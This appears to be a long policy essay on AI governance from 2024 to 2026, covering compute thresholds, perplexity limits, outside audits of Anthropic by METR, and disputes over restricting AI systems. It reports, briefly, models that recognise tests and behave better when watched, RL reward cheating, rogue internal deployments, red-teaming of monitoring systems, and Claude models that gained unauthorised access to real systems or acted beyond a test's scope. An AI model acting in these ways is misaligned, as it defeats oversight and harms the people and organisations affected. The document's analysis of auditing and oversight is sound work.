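Compute thresholds apply to developers whatever their nationality. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold for models at 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any developer was known to have used to train one at the time. Companies also had to report any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at top speed. At a realistic working speed, a cluster of that size would need about a month to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model and cluster thresholds covered the same kind of project.

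| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Telling the government about the training run and sharing safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk": notifying the European Commission within two weeks, testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft | Duties in force since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine since August 2026 |
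| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publishing a report on each new model and telling the state about critical safety incidents; developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |

New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10²⁶ threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027. Each threshold in the table identifies the developers from whom a government wants information and precautions. None of them prohibits training a model.

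The developer makes the initial compute calculation. Under SB 53, it must count the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The EU allows more discretion around its threshold. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it has not crossed the threshold.

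*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains California's SB 53 as a response to a dilemma much like Collingridge's, in which lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people unprotected. Under SB 53, companies therefore have to provide evidence that later laws can use, but they design their own precautions. California still has to settle which companies the law should cover, among other questions, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

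### Why a fixed threshold weakens

A FLOP threshold measures effort, while the risk comes from what the effort produces. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If so, the compute needed to match a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP shrinks quickly:

compute needed after t years = 10²⁶ ÷ 6^t

| | Compute needed | Chip rent at $2 an hour |
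|---|---|---|
| At first | 10²⁶ FLOP | about $140 million |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about $23 million |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about $4 million |

After about 15 months, such a model would fall below the EU's threshold as well as California's. The rate is uncertain, but a slower one would only delay this. At threefold a year, the model would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after a little over two years.

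Developers could spend these savings on still better models, which would keep the frontier above the threshold, but Anthropic's recent experience suggests that this has not always happened. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research.

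"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In an online discussion, a commenter called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, SB 53 would still apply to the company and its most capable models, but the law would not require a report on the company's other models, however widely people use them.

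According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. A bill it drafted for Congress uses that number. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected that the bill would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives his reasons: leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, and large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

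Kaplan's disclosure undercuts the figure of 10²⁷, at least for most of Anthropic's models. Sacks's point about cost is stronger, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million in chip rent, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A fixed threshold therefore catches a growing number of ordinary models as spending rises and misses a growing number of capable ones as algorithms improve. Adding a revenue test, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties, protects start-ups but exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

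Compute matters more for the company as a whole than for any one model. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore limit the compute a company spends on making its models more capable. A California bill, SB 27, takes up the idea. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. A company cannot escape such a test by training more efficiently, but somebody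 has to decide which of its computing counts as research.

### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the trained model instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is another way of writing the loss in the scaling laws. If p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the one that came second, and so on through n tokens, then:

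loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens. If better training raises the probability to one in two, perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity falls whether the improvement comes from more chips or a better algorithm, so a perplexity limit would not weaken as algorithms become more efficient. Developers would agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

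OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, tested on its own unpublished code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A FLOP count would not capture whatever part of this improvement came from better methods.

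Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's figures in return, but he objected to using loss as a limit. His strongest objection, which uses OpenAI's data, is that developers measure loss after pre-training, so it leaves out everything a model learns later through reinforcement learning. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

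| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable.

Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure at almost no cost. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a company could change the last stage of pre-training to make the number look worse without harming the final product. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that can never write the letter Z gives some words a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

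Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, misaligned behaviour fell steadily with model size, from a score of 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, and the largest model was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. He acknowledges that allowing more pre-training also carries a risk, because models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where people could read it.

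Larsen and colleagues would still adopt a perplexity limit as one part of a larger scheme. They worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could then advance very fast once the limit was lifted or broken. They also note that Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a company had complied.

Comparing companies by loss is also difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Anthropic's best released model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's 0.761, but this does not show that Anthropic's is better. A common test set would solve much of the problem, but outsiders still could not check loss the way they can check compute. A cloud company can count the chip-hours a customer uses, while only someone with access to the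 model can measure its loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models, including how much they speed up AI research. These measures also require access to the model.

### Capture and misuse

A government with the power to deny chips to reckless developers can also use it against the rivals of companies it favours. Influence over the licensing office also gives a person influence over the whole industry. Sastry and colleagues, five of whom worked at OpenAI, acknowledge this risk. They add that a regulator with every developer's compute records would be a prime target for spies, and that employees who moved between the regulator and the companies could take secrets with them.

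The American export controls give these worries some support. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the government received 25%. The government had justified the restrictions on national security grounds, and was now also earning money from exceptions to them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation involving Nvidia into diverted chips. They have not established that anyone did. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule, although BIS normally writes export rules itself.

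Experts also move between the two sides. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Such moves spread knowledge and do not prove regulatory capture, but they show how small the pool of experts is.

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards for compute regulation: governments should leave small-scale computing alone, protect privacy, restrict compute in advance only where the risk justifies it, review the controls regularly, and give those affected proper legal procedures. These would reduce accidental harm but do less against a government that wants to abuse its powers, because the same government would have to apply them.

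Points of control over compute exist whether or not governments use them. Nvidia, TSMC and the cloud companies already decide who gets chips, and they owe the public no explanation. The danger of government control also depends on the kind of power a rule creates. An office that issues licences can put a company out of business, while one that only receives reports can leak or ignore them. The compute thresholds now in force mostly require companies to report and take precautions, so they carry less of this risk than the export controls do.

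Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to agree before chips will carry out the most dangerous training runs. No government or company could then start such a run alone. But as with Collingridge's vetoes, any one of the parties could also block a useful project to gain an advantage over the others.

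## What outside evaluators and regulators can see, 2024 to 2026

A regulator can count a developer's chips from outside the company, but somebody has to examine the resulting model and the company's records to find out what the model can do or whether its safeguards work. Between 2024 and 2026, outsiders mostly did this with the developers' consent. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, obtained unusually deep access to Anthropic in 2026. It could publish its conclusions but not most of its best evidence.

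### Levels of access to a model

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify audits by what the developer lets the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's queries | That a fault exists, and roughly how often it appears in tests |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | How close the model came to a different answer |
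| White-box | The parameters and internal calculations, with freedom to retrain the model | Whether a harmful ability survives beneath the safety training |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results, documents and interviews with staff | Where a fault came from, and whether the company followed its own procedures |

An auditor who can only send queries can prove that a fault exists by finding one example, but cannot easily prove that it is rare. If a model fails with probability p on each query, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent queries is:

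(1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor who sends 3,000 queries and sees no failures cannot confidently rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, because a model that fails that often would still pass this test about one time in twenty. Such a model would fail about 100,000 times a day if it answered 100 million requests a day.

With white-box access, an auditor can use software to calculate how each small change to a query would affect the answer, and so search directly for queries that produce harmful answers instead of guessing. Retraining can also expose hidden abilities. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's paid retraining service and never saw the parameters. Casper and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for audits, in which auditors specify the tests and the developer's computers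 run them, so that the model cannot leak.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a stronger case for queries, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because queries test the finished system, work on any kind of model and expose fewer secrets. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is now doubtful. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass a black-box audit and still be unsafe, so auditors have a reason to look inside it as well.

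### What developers publish

People without special access depend on what developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency about how they built their leading models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive.

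IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask for such information before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. According to the index, this is because they want to avoid a low score but gain little from a very high one.

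Training data, training compute, and the use and effects of models after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. This is one reason Epoch AI has to estimate developers' compute from chip sales, spending and satellite images. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could score well by thoroughly describing an unsafe model. Scores also depend partly on effort, because companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked closely with the index's researchers did considerably better.

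### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed these reports since 2025. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR warned at the time that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

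METR has tended to accept Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the evidence for them. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, but METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on this evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields.

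In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers agreed that the risk had been low in July, and attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples, missing from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

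If models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to do great harm, they become less safe as their capabilities improve. How long the October judgement remains valid therefore depends on how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which METR was already studying.

### The November assessment

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this question from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. In Casper and colleagues' terms, METR had extensive outside-the-box access.

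METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment's benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's capability index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
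| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The lower figure of 1.4 could mean the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large. It could also mean the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times the old pace without that help.

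METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential details that might help competitors speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

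Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight. If METR is right, an exact account of how Anthropic sped up its research could help other developers do the same, which would add to the danger METR was assessing. But the information is also commercially valuable, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive influenced the redactions.

Anthropic had already given the public a simpler account than it gave the evaluators. In a public report in August, it said that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's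 models had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days after this review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

### Whether readers can trust the evaluator

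Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, had explained why such redactions matter. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argued that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other developers could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could form their own views. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

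The November assessment did not meet this standard, although METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the assessment. He suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

METR's access became more formal while it was still working on the assessment. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up the right to veto what they publish, but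 it can still require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that the company could not revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Money is a smaller concern, because METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it does accept access and computing from the companies it studies.

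METR's October review sharply criticised Anthropic when the company could have blocked publication, which is evidence that closeness to the company does not make METR timid. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot tell its examiners to leave.

### Models in use before release

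Developers use new models internally before releasing them to the public. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was "Model 2", which was available only to its own staff. The company judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Employees may use such a model to write the company's software or help train its successor, so a fault could do harm before any customer noticed it. Outsiders who track only released models also get a misleading picture of how fast models are improving. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, while the internal ones make a lasting acceleration look more likely.

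METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of this internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. METR also tested the systems meant to catch misbehaving agents. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

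Companies do not always know what their own records contain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In August, staff collecting material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious.

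The fourth case came to light because an outsider had asked for records, which is a good argument for outside review. But six METR researchers could never read 481 million transcripts, so they would have to rely on automated searches, probably using a model from the family they were investigating.

### A discovery that only the developers can explain

Developers may also learn things about the rest of the world before anyone else. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, disclosed that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer US standards, designed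 to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

Secrecy is easier to defend here than in the November assessment, because a published method could help attackers before anyone had replaced the weak algorithms. Some outside checking was possible without publication. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. But companies running affected systems could not tell from the statement which algorithm to replace, and other governments depended on the US government or the two developers for the details.

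### What regulators can demand

Some authorities can compel developers to provide information, and others have to ask for it.

| Authority | What it can demand by law | What it gets by consent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents from developers of general-purpose models, and access to the models for testing | Detailed safety reports from companies that signed the EU's code of practice |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing, as it has no statutory powers of its own | Models to test, sometimes with safeguards switched off |
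| US federal authorities | Answers to subpoenas and to orders from particular agencies | Models to test, and briefings on discoveries |

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, uses the Commission's powers under the AI Act. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for the source code, if documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying or if it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse access or give misleading answers. Companies that signed the code of practice have agreed to send the AI Office their model reports, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. European officials may therefore read safety evidence that is not public.

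These powers mostly concern models on the European market. The AI Act's introductory text excludes a model that a company uses only internally, if it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights. A research model like Model 2 may therefore fall outside the act until its developer releases it or builds a product on it.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send a state office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The companies carry out the assessments and write the summaries themselves. If they redact the safety documents they publish, they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years, so an investigator could later find out what a company had known.

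The federal reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 no longer apply, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main testing body for AI, works through agreements with developers. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions without first accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they test chatbots that act as companions to children. Congress can issue subpoenas, but it also relies on people who testify voluntarily. In September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

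Regulators also draw on the same small group of experts. METR assists the European AI Office, works with the British institute and belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety. A mistake in its methods could therefore affect several overseers at once.

### Whether consent is enough

The British institute's work shows how much a regulator can achieve without legal powers. It tested Mythos 5 with safeguards off and the internet deliberately switched on, which an ordinary customer could not have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings in August, and Anthropic published its own investigation in October. Voluntary access also worked for METR's November assessment,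 which drew on training records and interviews that most current laws do not routinely require. Company staff may also speak more openly to a visiting researcher than to an official who can fine their employer.

But these examples come from Anthropic, which had agreed to an examination and could still decline individual requests from METR. A developer with something to hide has more reason to refuse. The transparency index suggests that public pressure alone has not led most companies to disclose much, particularly about data and compute. In September 2026, companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not settle how much those evaluators may see or publish.

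Voluntary cooperation works well for finding out what to ask, but regulators need legal powers to get answers from unwilling companies. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, for example, but the AI Office can still demand its documents. Legal powers could also help with redactions. An official entitled to read all of METR's evidence could say publicly whether it supported the conclusions, without revealing how Anthropic had sped up its research. In the United States, getting that evidence from an unwilling company would probably take a subpoena.

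## Who can stop or restrict an AI system, 2025 to 2026

An evaluator who finds a dangerous fault in a model usually cannot withdraw the model. In 2026, developers made most of the decisions to hold a model back. The US government asked developers for promises, investigated two of them, and excluded one from defence work because it refused to lift restrictions. Chief executives, cabinet officials and judges made these decisions, few of which involved the kind of overseer Article 14 describes, who watches one system at work.

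### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Its reason, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, was that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Defenders need this skill to find and repair flaws, but attackers can use it to break in, so Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

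Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and Apple; the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the network-equipment maker Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux operating system. Nearly 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more. Starting with the makers of widely used software was sensible, because repairing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects everyone who uses it. But all eleven partners are American, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also among the five largest owners of AI compute. A hospital or foreign government that Anthropic had not chosen could not use the model to test its own systems, and Anthropic did not have to explain why.

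A company that restricts access to a model can easily correct mistakes. It can add or remove a partner at any time, and a mistake affects a few hundred organisations at most, whereas nobody can recall published parameters. However, restricting access protects only temporarily. If open-weight models stay about four months behind the best closed ones, defenders have roughly that long before attackers can run a similar model.

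Anthropic could restrict its model without anyone's help, but repairing the flaws that such models find depends on many other people, who may not be able to use the time gained by the restriction well. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching those flaws. In November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported a count by the security firm VulnCheck of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Maintainers had fixed 217 and had received reports of another 4,866, so they had fixed about 4%.

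### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed limits

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of that kind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect its parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. He called the delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company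 with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project were less impressed, estimating that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of six weeks. Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, because he was describing the cost to Anthropic and they were estimating the effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Other developers kept training, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. The forecast covers only timing, so it leaves out any benefit from better security, which may have been the more useful result.

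Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and its benefits are large. He wants developers to slow down enough to steer. Until now he has relied on what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

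Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, but that a company in the lead also speeds up the field. Anthropic can therefore delay only while it stays near the front. He now also wants legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how fast frontier AI advances, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems largely take over the work of building better AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

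OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's announcement. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, possibly measured by perplexity, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Such an agreement would fix the main weakness of Anthropic's delay, which is that a company that slows down hands its lead to a rival. But competitors would have to discuss holding back their products, and some customers had already sued them over that possibility.

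### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat company leaders' public support for slower development as evidence of an unlawful agreement. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, but a company may decide on its own to slow down. Courts normally require more evidence of an agreement than similar behaviour or public statements, so the subscribers may struggle to prove their case.

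The few companies that could make AI safer by slowing down together could also use safety as an excuse to hold back better or cheaper products, and it would be hard to tell from outside which they were doing. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance would be easier to revise if companies abused it.

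The law therefore allows each company to take a step like Anthropic's on its own, although the forecasters estimate that this achieves little. Companies would achieve more by acting together, but the law makes that risky.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous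 warfare, and argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

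Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and accused it of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The two bans behind this veto were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Lin found it undisputed that once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot see what users ask, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. So if Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in a military copy of Claude, it could only ask the Pentagon to switch the model off.

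Anthropic could not keep the Pentagon from buying AI elsewhere. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A developer that refuses can withhold only its own models, so the effect of its refusal depends on whether competitors refuse too.

### Two courts, two answers

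Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that this partly accounts for the different results.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: the designation was unlawful | 25 September 2026: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
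| View of the government's motive | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

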